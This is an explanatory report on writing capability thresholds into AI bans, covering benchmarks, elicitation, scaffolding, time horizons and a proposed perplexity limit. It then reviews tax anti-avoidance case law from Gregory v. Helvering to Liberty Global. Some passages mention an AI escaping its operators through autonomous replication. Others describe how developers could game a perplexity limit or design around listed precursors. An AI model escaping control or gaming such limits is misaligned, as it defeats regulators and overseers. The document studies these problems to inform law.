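Readers who discussed Hernandez's post mostly shared her aim but doubted that anyone could achieve it yet. One pointed out that nobody knows which abilities make a system catastrophic. Because systems could become that dangerous before anyone has an accurate definition, this reader would start with a ban that is plainly too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves.

Hernandez agreed that legislators shouldn't wait for a perfect definition. But if she is right about the politics, the broad version would be hard to pass. She thinks governments won't halt all advanced AI development, so a ban has to be narrow enough to leave useful work alone. The response to the September 2026 bill gives her view some support. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

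Another reader doubted her premise because most AGI ban proposals they had seen would limit compute or chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was too broad and explained that she had been thinking of public campaigns. She accepted that a hard limit on chips is at least workable, though companies could get around it.

Hernandez cited the US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, as an example of defining a term properly, since Congress had listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. A reader replied that most of the features had little to do with how deadly a gun was. Some semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal even though they are more powerful than the military-looking rifles that Congress wanted off the market.

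The history of the ban mostly supports this reader's view. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine counted as an assault weapon if it had two features from a list that included a pistol grip, a folding stock and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed a feature or two and kept selling rifles that fired just as fast. The maker of the TEC-9, a pistol that the law banned by name, sold a slightly altered version as the AB-10, for "After Ban". The limit on magazines was better designed, as the reader acknowledged, because it affects how long an attacker can shoot before reloading.

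A list of AI precursors could fail in the same way. Autonomous replication is a reasonable concern if the main danger is a system that escapes its operators, but it is irrelevant to a model that stays on its own servers and helps someone design a virus. A developer could satisfy the law by removing the ability to replicate, yet leave the rest of the model as dangerous as before. The September bill's longer list reduces this problem, and its "could lead to" wording might reduce it further, but both make the bill cover more systems that pose little danger.

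### Proving what a model can do

Suppose legislators write a fairly precise law about one ability. It covers any model that can complete at least half the exercises in an official set of simulated cyberattacks. The regulator gives a model one attempt at each exercise, and the model completes 30% of them, so the law doesn't apply.

The result changes if the model gets more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the model would succeed at least once in four attempts on 76% of the exercises (1 − 0.7^4). In practice the model would fail some exercises every time, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily be more than half. Whether it is fair to allow four attempts depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again without getting caught needs only one success, while a hospital wouldn't call a system able to prescribe drugs if it got the dose right once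 in four tries.

The choice of exercises matters just as much. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, tend to use ones that are easy to mark. A multiple-choice virology exam, for example, tests knowledge, but a person trying to make a virus also needs help when an experiment goes wrong. Bullock and colleagues say it is notoriously difficult to build benchmarks that capture the range of things general-purpose models do. They suggest putting a more general description in the statute and leaving specific tests to regulations, which officials can update.

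Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out an ability. One tester might type in the exercise and take the first answer, while another testing the same model might spend a month improving the instructions, let the model work for hours and train it further on similar problems. The phrase "easily be modified to exhibit" in the sponsors' summary of the September bill allows for some of this effort, but it is unclear whether a month of specialist work counts as easy, and the answer changes as retraining tools get cheaper.

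What a model can do also depends on the software around it, often called scaffolding. A language model by itself only produces text. With a program that runs its code, shows it the errors and lets it try again, the same model may be able to break into a computer. If a law covers models, a developer can argue that the ability comes from the customer's program. But if it covers complete systems, each customer may have built a different one, and the developer will have tested none of them. The EU's criteria for designation partly address this by including the tools a model can access.

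Passing a test is good evidence that a model has the regulated capability, as long as the answers weren't in its training data. Failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because tests can understate what a model can do. The burden of proof may therefore decide borderline cases. A developer benefits from weak tests if the regulator has to show that the model has the capability, but if the developer has to show that it doesn't, some harmless models will stay off the market because their developers can't prove it.

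Laws that ban development also face a timing problem. Developers can test a model during training, but the model may acquire the forbidden trait between two tests. Under the September bill, the company would then already possess an illegal system. Whether the company had been reckless would presumably depend on how often it tested and what the earlier results suggested.

### Why measurement is getting harder

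Rapid progress makes all of this harder. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports the "time horizon" of models on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

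A time horizon would make an attractive legal threshold because it is a single number, doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, and compares models with people. But measuring it requires timing people on the same tasks. Timing three specialists on each of 100 tasks that last 27 hours would take 8,100 hours of skilled work, about four years for one full-time employee. If the trend continues, the tasks will have to be twice as long within four months.

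METR's newer tasks also have answers that a tester can check, but much of the work that matters to a law on dangerous capabilities, such as choosing a promising line of research or persuading an official, has no such answer. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a regulator would have more trouble defending in court a judgment about how well a model does them. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so comparing them with people gives little idea of how much further they have gone.

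Officials would struggle to keep a threshold up to date. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and publish a final version, which takes several months to several years, according to Bullock and colleagues. A threshold set at ten times the current record could be out of date by the time it takes effect, unless the agency is allowed to move faster.

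The courts may also reject an agency's test. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Bullock and colleagues give the example of a dispute over the term "small electric motor". The Department of Energy decided that it included motors of up to 3 horsepower, manufacturers objected to including any above 1 horsepower, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that turned "greatly accelerate" into a number could face the same challenge. Congress can largely prevent this by expressly telling the agency to define the term.

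### Perplexity as a capability limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This would be an agreement between companies, but a legislature could adopt the same measure.

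Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and combines these over all N tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

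The measure avoids several problems with testing. It can be taken without timing specialists at work or asking judges to mark answers, and any fresh text can serve as the test. It also tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more data, so they can forecast it before a training run, much as they can estimate compute.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a stand-in for the abilities people worry about. A limit on perplexity would therefore be another technical proxy in practice, even if it was meant to limit capability. Human performance is also little help in setting the limit. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in 2022 that people were already worse than quite small language models at predicting the next token.

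Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

One way to game a perplexity measure is to flatten the model's probabilities. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 every time, its perplexity is about 1.1. If the developer lowers that probability to 0.5 but keeps the correct token as the model's first choice, perplexity rises to 2, and anyone who always takes the first choice still gets the same text. An inspector with access to the model could probably detect this.

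Kaplan's other objection, that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, is harder to answer. Such training can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and sometimes makes that prediction worse. A company at the limit could stop pretraining, spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning and release a more capable model with the same or higher perplexity. This could happen even if the company wasn't trying to avoid the limit, since many companies were already shifting their spending towards reinforcement learning.

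Companies would also have to agree on a unit. Two models can predict a passage equally well and still get different perplexity scores if they split it into different numbers of tokens. If each has 500 bits of total uncertainty, a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a perplexity of 2^(500/250), or 4, while one that splits it into 200 has a perplexity of 2^(500/200), or about 5.7. Dividing the 500 bits by the number of characters instead removes the difference. An agreement would still need to specify the text and whether the limit applies to the model before or after reinforcement learning.

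## When do courts look past the form of a tax scheme?

Few courts have ruled on a product redesigned to escape an AI law, but courts have ruled on similar arrangements in tax cases since the 1930s. They generally respect the form a taxpayer chose, even if the taxpayer chose it only to save tax. They look past it when the arrangement as a whole isn't the kind the legislature had in mind. American judges took this approach in 1935. British judges upheld the form in a famous case four months later and took nearly 70 years to settle on a similar approach.

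### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the profit. If United sold them, it would owe tax on the gain, and when it paid her the proceeds as a dividend she would owe surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. The US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) gives the dates of the route she took instead:

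1. On 18 September she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
2. On 21 September United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received its only assets, the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Tax law exempted shares that a company distributed to its owners under a "reorganization". The definition was based on form and covered any transfer of assets from one company to another if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Step 2 fitted that definition exactly, so Gregory reported no dividend, only a capital gain of $76,007.88 on the final sale. The tax commissioner treated the whole plan as a dividend and demanded much more tax.

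The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory because Averill was a real company and the transfers had happened. The Board also saw little room to read anything further into a statute that Congress had written in such detail.

Judge Learned Hand reversed that decision in the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". According to the committee reports, Congress had created the exemption so that tax wouldn't obstruct ordinary business transactions. Averill never did any business, so Gregory had no business reason to reorganise.

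The Supreme Court upheld Hand's ruling, relying on another phrase in the statute, "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization", which it took to mean reorganising a business. Both courts said they were not penalising Gregory's wish to save tax. They asked whether, apart from that motive, she had done the kind of thing the statute was meant to cover. In practice it is hard to set motive aside, because the obvious way to find out whether a step had a business purpose is to ask why the taxpayer took it.

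### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

The House of Lords accepted the form of a tax-saving arrangement in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (decided 1935, reported 1936).

The Duke could not deduct his servants' wages from his income when calculating surtax, but he could deduct annual payments that he owed under a deed. In August 1930 he signed a deed promising his gardener, Frank Allman, 38 shillings a week for seven years or until one of them died. Allman would get the money even if he stopped working for the Duke, but he stayed on and his total pay didn't change. Lord Atkin, one of the five judges, gave the example of a servant who earned 60 shillings a week before the deed. Afterwards the Duke paid him 38 shillings under the deed, which he could deduct, and 22 in wages.

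Under the deed, Allman could still have claimed his full wages on top of the 38 shillings, so the Duke's solicitors wrote to him saying they expected him "in practice" to be content with his usual total. The government argued that the payments were wages in substance.

Four of the judges disagreed. Lord Tomlin held that people may lawfully arrange their finances to reduce their tax, and he rejected the idea that courts could instead tax "the substance" of an arrangement. For the majority, the substance was the legal rights the arrangement created, and Allman had a right to 38 shillings a week even if he did no more work. Lord Macmillan doubted that many employers would take that risk.

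Lord Atkin agreed that a court should keep to the legal effect of the documents, but he dissented over the effect of the letter. The solicitors had signed it over a contract stamp and Allman had signed an acknowledgement, so Atkin read it as a binding agreement to accept the deed money as part of the existing wage. On that reading, the letter and deed formed one bargain, and the Duke was paying wages.

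The two cases are closer than their results suggest. Like the majority in London, Hand defended the right to arrange one's affairs to reduce tax. The facts were different, since Allman, the Duke's gardener, could have resigned and still collected his money until 1937, while the Averill company existed only to pass on some shares. But the American judges also asked what Congress meant by a reorganisation, whereas the majority in London concentrated on what the documents obliged the Duke to do.

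### The American doctrines

American courts developed several overlapping doctrines from *Gregory* and similar cases. Congress wrote one of them, the economic substance doctrine, into the tax code in 2010.

Substance over form is the broadest doctrine courts use to look past the form of a tax scheme. Judges decide the tax based on what the parties did in economic terms, whatever they called it. In a 1939 case, a department store had transferred its buildings to a bank and leased them back for 99 years. The Supreme Court treated the "rent" as interest on a loan and the store as the real owner.

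Under the business purpose doctrine, a transaction needs a reason apart from tax, and Gregory's had none. Advisers can often supply a business reason afterwards, so courts also look at whether the transaction changed anything besides the tax bill.

"Sham" has a narrow British meaning and a wider American one. In Britain, a sham is a document or transaction that is presented as one thing but is another. If the Duke and Allman had secretly agreed that the deed would never take effect, it would have been a sham, and using it to claim a deduction would have been evasion. American judges also use the word for transactions that did take place. Hand called Gregory's steps a sham while accepting that they "were real".

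A clearer American example is *Knetsch v. United States* (1960). Karl Knetsch borrowed $4 million from an insurance company at 3.5% interest to buy the company's own bonds, which earned 2.5%. He was certain to lose money before tax, but he hoped to deduct the interest from his other income. The Supreme Court called the transaction a sham because he could gain nothing of substance from it except the deduction.

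The step transaction doctrine lets a court treat several formal steps as one transaction. American courts use three tests to decide when to do so, and the tests can give different answers, as Gregory's plan shows.

| Test | When a court combines the steps | Gregory's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The taxpayer was legally bound to complete the later steps when taking the first | Probably not met, since she controlled both companies and could have stopped |
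| End result | The taxpayer intended from the start to reach a particular result through all the steps | Met |
| Interdependence | The earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones | Met, since Averill was useless to her unless it passed on the shares |

The binding commitment test is the most predictable and the easiest to avoid, because a taxpayer can leave the last step out of the contract. The other two tests depend on intentions and plans, and taxpayers as well as tax authorities sometimes rely on them. In 1982 McDonald's persuaded an appeals court to combine its purchase of some franchises, paid for in shares, with the sellers' sale of those shares a few months later. The sellers had no obligation to sell, but they had always wanted cash, and treating the two steps as one gave McDonald's a better tax result.

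### A bank that couldn't own its headquarters

Courts applying these doctrines can still accept a form that saves tax. In the late 1960s, Worthen Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted to build a new headquarters. State law capped the interest it could offer investors, and it needed regulators' permission to put so much money into a building. The regulators accepted a sale and leaseback, but the federal regulator required an independent owner. Several investors made proposals, and Worthen chose the Frank Lyon Company, a distributor of home furnishings and appliances.

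Lyon bought the building for about $7.64 million, of which it borrowed $7.14 million from an insurer, New York Life, and supplied $500,000 itself. Worthen leased the building for 25 years at a rent that exactly covered Lyon's loan payments. It could also buy the building back on certain dates by paying off the loan and returning Lyon's $500,000 with 6% compound interest. After 25 years the loan would be gone and the price would be:

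$500,000 × 1.06^25 ≈ $2.15 million

The price would not depend on the building's value. Lyon claimed an owner's tax deductions for depreciation and loan interest. The government argued that Lyon had merely lent Worthen $500,000 and was passing Worthen's mortgage payments on to New York Life.

The US Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Lyon in *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978). Lyon alone owed New York Life the money, so it faced a serious loss if Worthen Bank failed. Banking rules had prevented Worthen from using an ordinary mortgage. The government also lost little or no revenue, because Worthen could have claimed the same depreciation if it had kept the building. The court held that a deal's form should stand when the deal has "economic substance", was encouraged by business or regulatory reasons, and was not shaped solely by tax avoidance.

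Justice Stevens thought the majority had looked at the wrong facts. If Worthen bought the building back, Lyon would get its money plus interest, as a lender would, whether the building had doubled in value or halved. The majority replied that Worthen might never buy it back, and the trial judge had found a purchase very unlikely. Stevens thought it speculative to classify the deal by what might happen 25 years later. The judges agreed on the contracts and the sums but disagreed about which features make someone an owner, and a lawyer advising Lyon in 1968 could not have been sure of the answer.

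### Two loans that cancelled out

British courts kept to the *Westminster* approach for decades, and by the 1970s advisers were selling ready-made schemes that depended on it. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, bought one in 1973 to offset a taxable gain of £187,977.

Ramsay paid £185,034 for shares in a company called Caithmead and lent it two sums of £218,750, both at 11% interest. The terms allowed Ramsay to move interest from one loan to the other, once. A week later it cut the first loan's rate to zero and raised the second's to 22%, which made the second much more valuable. The scheme was then supposed to produce two results:

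- Ramsay sold the second loan for £391,481. It claimed that the gain of £172,731 was exempt from tax.
- If Caithmead repaid a loan early, it had to pay the face value or the market value, whichever was higher. It therefore stood to pay back far more than it had borrowed, and its shares became almost worthless. Ramsay sold them for £9,387 and claimed a deductible loss of £175,647.

The gain and the loss differed by only £2,916. A finance house had lent the money on terms that guaranteed repayment, and the consultants called the plan a "pure tax avoidance scheme" in a letter. But every document was genuine, so a court reading *Westminster* strictly would treat each step separately.

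In the House of Lords decision *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), Lord Wilberforce kept the *Westminster* principle but refused to view documents "in blinkers". If the parties had planned several steps as one operation, a court could consider the steps together. The steps in *Ramsay* had together produced neither a gain nor a loss.

Ramsay's lawyers had argued that only Parliament should close such gaps. Wilberforce answered that leaving it to Parliament would cost other taxpayers money, overload Parliament with amendments, or most likely do both. In his view, the House of Lords (1981) was applying an existing tax to new devices, and the capital gains tax "was created to operate in the real world".

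### A company in the Isle of Man

The steps in Ramsay's scheme cancelled each other out, and lower courts at first assumed that the ruling covered only schemes of that kind. The Dawson family's scheme, by contrast, had lasting effects. The Dawsons had agreed in principle to sell their family companies to a buyer called Wood Bastow, but selling directly would have meant paying capital gains tax at once. According to vLex's *Furniss v Dawson; Murdoch v Dawson*, they had a new company, Greenjacket, set up in the Isle of Man in December 1971 and exchanged their shares for shares in it. Greenjacket then sold the family companies to Wood Bastow for cash.

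The family argued that the exchange was exempt and that they would owe tax only when they disposed of their Greenjacket shares. The scheme had lasting legal effects because Greenjacket still existed and held the money.

In *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984), the House of Lords unanimously taxed the family as if they had sold directly to Wood Bastow. Lord Brightman set two conditions for doing this, according to the case summary *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson*. The parties must have planned the series of transactions in advance, and the series must include steps with no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. Lord Roskill hoped the decision would finally exorcise the Duke of Westminster's "ghost".

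Lord Scarman went further and thought that judges could set the limits of acceptable avoidance better than "the blunt instrument of legislation". The courts seemed to have given themselves a general power to disregard steps they disliked, but the House of Lords soon limited it in *Craven v White* (1988). The seller in that case had set up a similar Isle of Man company before it was certain who would buy the business or whether any sale would go through. The Lords decided by three votes to two that the later sale wasn't part of a preordained series, so the tax deferral stood.

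### The pipeline under the Irish Sea

The House of Lords clarified the principle in 2004, in a case that the taxpayer won. Ireland's state gas company had built a pipeline from Scotland to Ireland. On 31 December 1993 it sold part of the pipeline to Barclays Mercantile, a leasing company, for about £91 million and leased it back for more than 30 years. A business could claim tax allowances for equipment that it owned and had bought "wholly and exclusively for the purposes of the trade", and Barclays Mercantile's trade was leasing.

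The tax authority objected that the money had gone round in a circle, as in *Ramsay*. The gas company had to deposit the £91 million as security for its rent, and the deposit was passed back to the Barclays group. The gas company already had its pipeline and couldn't freely spend the proceeds.

In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004), all five House of Lords judges contributed to a single opinion. Parliament had created the tax allowance to reflect the falling value of equipment, a loss that falls on the owner. The conditions for the allowance concerned what the leasing company had spent and why, not what the seller did with the money. Almost 11 years after the sale, Barclays Mercantile had "finally succeeded" (Miller, 2004, *Please, Re-Lease Me …!*).

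The scheme in *Ramsay* failed because the statute taxed gains and losses, and the scheme's circular payments produced neither. Circular payments didn't matter to an allowance for buying equipment. The judges regretted that tax lawyers had come to see *Ramsay* as "governed by special rules of its own", a passage the Supreme Court quoted in *UBS Ag and Another v Revenue and Customs* in 2016. The aim had been only to read tax statutes by their purpose, as courts already read other laws. Tax Journal gives the usual test as whether the provision, "construed purposively", applies to the transaction, "viewed realistically".

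Courts can still use this method to defeat a scheme, as they did in the UBS case. The bank paid bonuses in shares that carried a restriction intended to qualify them for a tax exemption. The restriction was a short-lived condition linked to a stock market index and had nothing to do with the bank's business. The court decided that Parliament had meant the exemption to cover only restrictions with a business or commercial purpose, so it did not apply.

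The method's results are not always predictable. In a 2025 case involving Royal Bank of Canada, the Supreme Court's judges disagreed about when and how *Ramsay* applies, and a commentary on Mondaq concludes that the law remains unclear.

### What a court needs

A court can interpret a provision by its purpose only if it can work out that purpose. In *Gregory*, the court found it in the committee reports. In *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), the UK Supreme Court inferred it from the structure and history of a property tax. The tax on empty buildings fell on the "owner", which the law defined as the person entitled to possession, so landlords leased them to shell companies that had no assets and soon went into liquidation or were dissolved. Parliament taxed empty buildings partly to get them back into use, which the shell companies could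 not do. The court therefore allowed the councils to pursue the landlords.

Some provisions give courts much less room to look past the form. Suppose a country taxes anyone who spends at least 183 days there in a year, and a banker leaves after 182. The purpose is to tax people with a real connection to the country, but the legislature chose a day count so that nobody would have to argue about connections. A court that taxed the banker anyway would replace that rule with a standard based on connection.

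The court also needs to see the whole arrangement. Ramsay's consultants had described their plan in writing, and the Duke's solicitors kept a copy of the letter they had written. Advisers learned to leave the outcome slightly uncertain so that the steps would look independent. On the day it decided *Barclays Mercantile*, the House of Lords rejected a scheme by the insurer Scottish Provident that deliberately included a small risk that a later step would not happen. The judges treated the steps as one because the risk had no commercial purpose and the parties had expected the plan to go through.

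Finally, someone has to establish what the arrangement changed in practice, such as who would lose money if a borrower failed or a building fell in value. Tax courts do this with hindsight. The main cases here reached their final rulings about five to twelve years after the transactions, when the judges could see that Averill had never traded and that Allman had kept drawing the same pay. A court can still collect unpaid tax, with interest, after such a delay.

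## What happened when anti-avoidance rules were written into tax statutes?

Canada enacted a general rule against abusive tax avoidance in 1988. The United States wrote its economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, and the United Kingdom adopted a general rule in 2013. These statutes settled some questions that had divided judges, but their wording led to new disputes. In 2025 and 2026, for example, American judges disagreed over the word "relevant" in the US statute.

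### Section 7701(o) of the US tax code

Before 2010, American courts disagreed about what a taxpayer had to show under the doctrine. Some required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a business purpose, some accepted either, and others weighed a longer list of factors. Section 7701(o) requires both. A transaction has economic substance only if, leaving federal income tax aside:

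- it "changes in a meaningful way" the taxpayer's economic position
- the taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" for entering into it

Congress also limited how far a taxpayer can rely on an expected profit, which counts only if its present value is substantial compared with the present value of the expected tax saving. Suppose a deal is expected to earn $50,000 before tax and save $5 million in tax. The profit is 1% of the saving and would probably not count, though Congress set no percentage. According to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026), Congress wanted to stop taxpayers from relying on remote and unlikely profits.

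The two tests apply only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Courts must decide whether it is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the section. A House committee report gives examples of basic choices that Congress meant to leave alone, such as financing a business with debt instead of shares, or organising a company. But the statute lists no such exceptions, so taxpayers have no clear safe harbour.

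A taxpayer who loses under the doctrine owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Taxpayers can escape most penalties of this kind by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, for instance by relying on a competent independent adviser, but Congress removed that defence for transactions without economic substance. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was cautious at first, and from 2011 until 2022 its examiners needed a senior official's approval to invoke the doctrine.

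### A surgeon's insurance companies

In November 2025, the Tax Court, which hears disputes with the IRS before the taxpayer has to pay, first ruled on when section 7701(o) applies. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, had set up two insurance companies of his own to insure his medical businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and each insurer owed tax only on its investment income as long as its premiums stayed within a yearly limit, $1.2 million for most of the period. Raising the premiums toward the limit therefore let more income escape tax.

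Patel's assistant asked his advisers "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning the insurer he owned. The actuary changed the premiums on request. Over four years the businesses paid about $4.5 million to Patel's insurers, while still buying commercial cover for many of the same risks at $68,000 to $106,000 a year. About half the premiums went into a shared pool, and much of that money came back within a year.

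The court had already disallowed the deductions in 2024 because the arrangement wasn't insurance, so only penalties remained in dispute. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, Judge Jones (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply the two tests, because otherwise the word "relevant" would have no effect. To decide, the court looked for similar cases. The closest was a 1995 ruling against a company that had insured itself through a thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda, so the court concluded that the doctrine was relevant to Patel's insurers too.

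That method gives little guidance on a new kind of transaction. The court added that judges are as free to find new uses for the doctrine as they were before 2010, so the separate decision may not exclude many transactions. Federal Tax Procedure reports that the taxpayers in *Kadau*, a later Tax Court case about another small insurer, conceded that the doctrine was relevant.

Non-disclosure doubled the penalty rate from 20% to 40%. Patel and his wife had understated their 2014 tax by $484,420, so the higher rate would raise that year's penalty from $96,884 to $193,768. The court applied the 40% rate for 2014 and 2015. A taxpayer need not recite every fact, but must give more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". The couple's returns hadn't revealed, among other things, that money flowed back to the family or how the premiums were calculated.

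The lack of a good-faith defence made less difference, because Patel would have owed a 20% penalty anyway. The court also found him negligent, a ground on which he could plead good faith, and it rejected that plea.

### Project Soy, step by step

Liberty Global, Inc. is the American arm of an international telecommunications group whose parent, Liberty Global plc, is British. Through a British subsidiary, the American company held 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding, a listed Belgian company that owned the cable operator Telenet Group. The group wanted to move this stake directly to the British parent. A simple sale would have produced a $2.4 billion gain taxable in the US.

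Two provisions of the 2017 tax reform gave American companies a way to avoid tax. The first let them deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries in full, and the tax code treats the gain on selling such a subsidiary as a dividend, up to the subsidiary's accumulated earnings. The second was GILTI, a new tax on foreign subsidiaries' current earnings that Congress added to balance the deduction. An American shareholder owed GILTI only if it still held the shares on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year.

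The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) sets out the plan, which the company called Project Soy, most fully in the dissenting opinion:

1. On 26 December 2018 Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave its owner, Telenet Group Holding, a claim for roughly that amount. American tax law ignored the claim because it treated the two companies as one.
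2. Telenet Group sold a financing company to Telenet Group Holding for $4. The financing company had lent money to Telenet Group, and American tax law ignored those loans as well.
3. Telenet Group changed its Belgian legal form, which made it a separate corporation for American tax purposes. On paper, its owner had now exchanged the whole business for shares, debt and debt-like preferred stock. The debt and preferred stock produced a gain of $4.6 billion, which increased the holding company's earnings.
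4. On 28 December the British subsidiary sold its stake in Telenet Group Holding to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note, making a gain of $2.4 billion.

The holding company now had enough earnings for the American company to treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it. The earnings from step 3 also escaped GILTI, because no American company held the shares on 31 December.

The outcome also depended on a rule in the 2017 reform that counted the British parent's shares as also belonging to its American subsidiary when determining who controlled a company. The Belgian company therefore stayed American-controlled for tax purposes until the end of the year, when it had no actual American shareholder to tax. Without that rule, the day of the sale would have counted as its last day under American control, and GILTI would have applied.

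The law firm Davis Polk describes the opening as a gap between the effective dates of the deduction and GILTI. That gap existed because the deduction applied to dividends paid from 1 January 2018, while GILTI applied only from a subsidiary's first tax year starting after 2017. A subsidiary whose tax year ended in November therefore had eleven months in which the deduction applied but GILTI did not. The courts' opinions describe a different gap in Project Soy, which the last-day rule created.

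### From a refund claim to the appeals court

The company knew that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively, and the Treasury did so in June 2019. The company's first return followed the new regulation, reporting almost $2 billion of GILTI and a deduction of about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return that claimed the full $2.4 billion deduction, and in 2020 it sued for a refund of roughly $110 million.

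A federal judge struck down the regulation in 2022 because the Treasury had issued it without first taking public comments. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine and won in October 2023. *Economic Substance Doctrine Applies in Liberty Global Refund Suit* (Tax Notes, 2023) reproduces the opinion, in which the judge disregarded steps 1 to 3. Without the earnings from those steps, the gain in step 4 was taxable and the company had no right to the deduction.

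The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result by two votes to one on 21 April 2026. The company asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, but they refused on 17 August, with three of twelve voting in favour. Judge Allison Eid, joined by two colleagues, dissented from the refusal in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The company had until mid-November to ask the Supreme Court for review, unless that court extended the deadline.

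The company had sued to recover tax it had already paid, and the judges decided only whether it was entitled to the deduction. Proskauer reports that the appeals court imposed a 40% penalty, but neither court's opinion contains one.

### Four views of "relevant"

The company had admitted that steps 1 to 3 failed both tests in section 7701(o), so its case depended on showing that the doctrine wasn't relevant.

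| View | When the doctrine is relevant | Project Soy |
|---|---|---|
| District court, 2023 | When a transaction fails the two tests | Relevant |
| Tax Court in *Patel*, 2025 | When earlier courts applied it to similar transactions | Not considered |
| Tenth Circuit majority, 2026 | When a taxpayer uses tax provisions mechanically to get a benefit Congress didn't intend | Relevant |
| Judge Eid's dissents, 2026 | When the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive | Not relevant |

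The trial judge's view, which the judge introduced with the words "At the risk of tautology", has an obvious problem because tax law offers many choices that people make only for tax reasons. The company gave the example of a married couple, who may file one return or two, whichever costs less. The judge replied that filing a return isn't a transaction. But selling shares is a transaction, and courts have long respected an investor's choice to sell on 31 December so that a loss this year lowers the tax bill.

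Eid would protect such choices by looking at the wording of the provision. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine to interpret words that can refer to economic facts, such as "reorganization" in *Gregory* and "indebtedness" in *Knetsch*. When a company sells a subsidiary doesn't depend on interpreting such a word. Eid also pointed out that the government would have taxed the earnings from step 3 under GILTI if the group had waited until the new year to sell. She thought the government couldn't call the same earnings artificial on 28 December and real on 31 December.

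This is a good argument about the earnings but a less convincing one about the plan. The company admitted that it probably wouldn't have taken the first three steps without the fourth. It had no reason to create billions of dollars in taxable earnings unless it expected to escape the tax on them.

The majority called the dispute over a separate relevance test "a red herring", because the doctrine was relevant either way. The majority's own standard depends on what Congress intended, and the company hadn't claimed that Congress intended this result, so the judges didn't have to show how they would decide a closer case. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that business groups supporting a rehearing argued that the ruling gives the IRS a blank cheque. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit (4/30/26)* (2026) agrees with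 the majority.

### Canada's three stages

Canada and the UK have general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs), which let the authorities cancel tax benefits from arrangements that comply with the words of tax law and abuse its purpose. In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court had refused to require a business purpose for every transaction, and Parliament responded four years later with section 245 of the Income Tax Act. The court set out how to apply it in *Canada Trustco* (2005):

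1. Did a transaction, or a series of transactions, produce a tax benefit?
2. Was it an avoidance transaction, meaning one that lacked a genuine main purpose other than the benefit?
3. Was the avoidance abusive, because it defeated the object, spirit and purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

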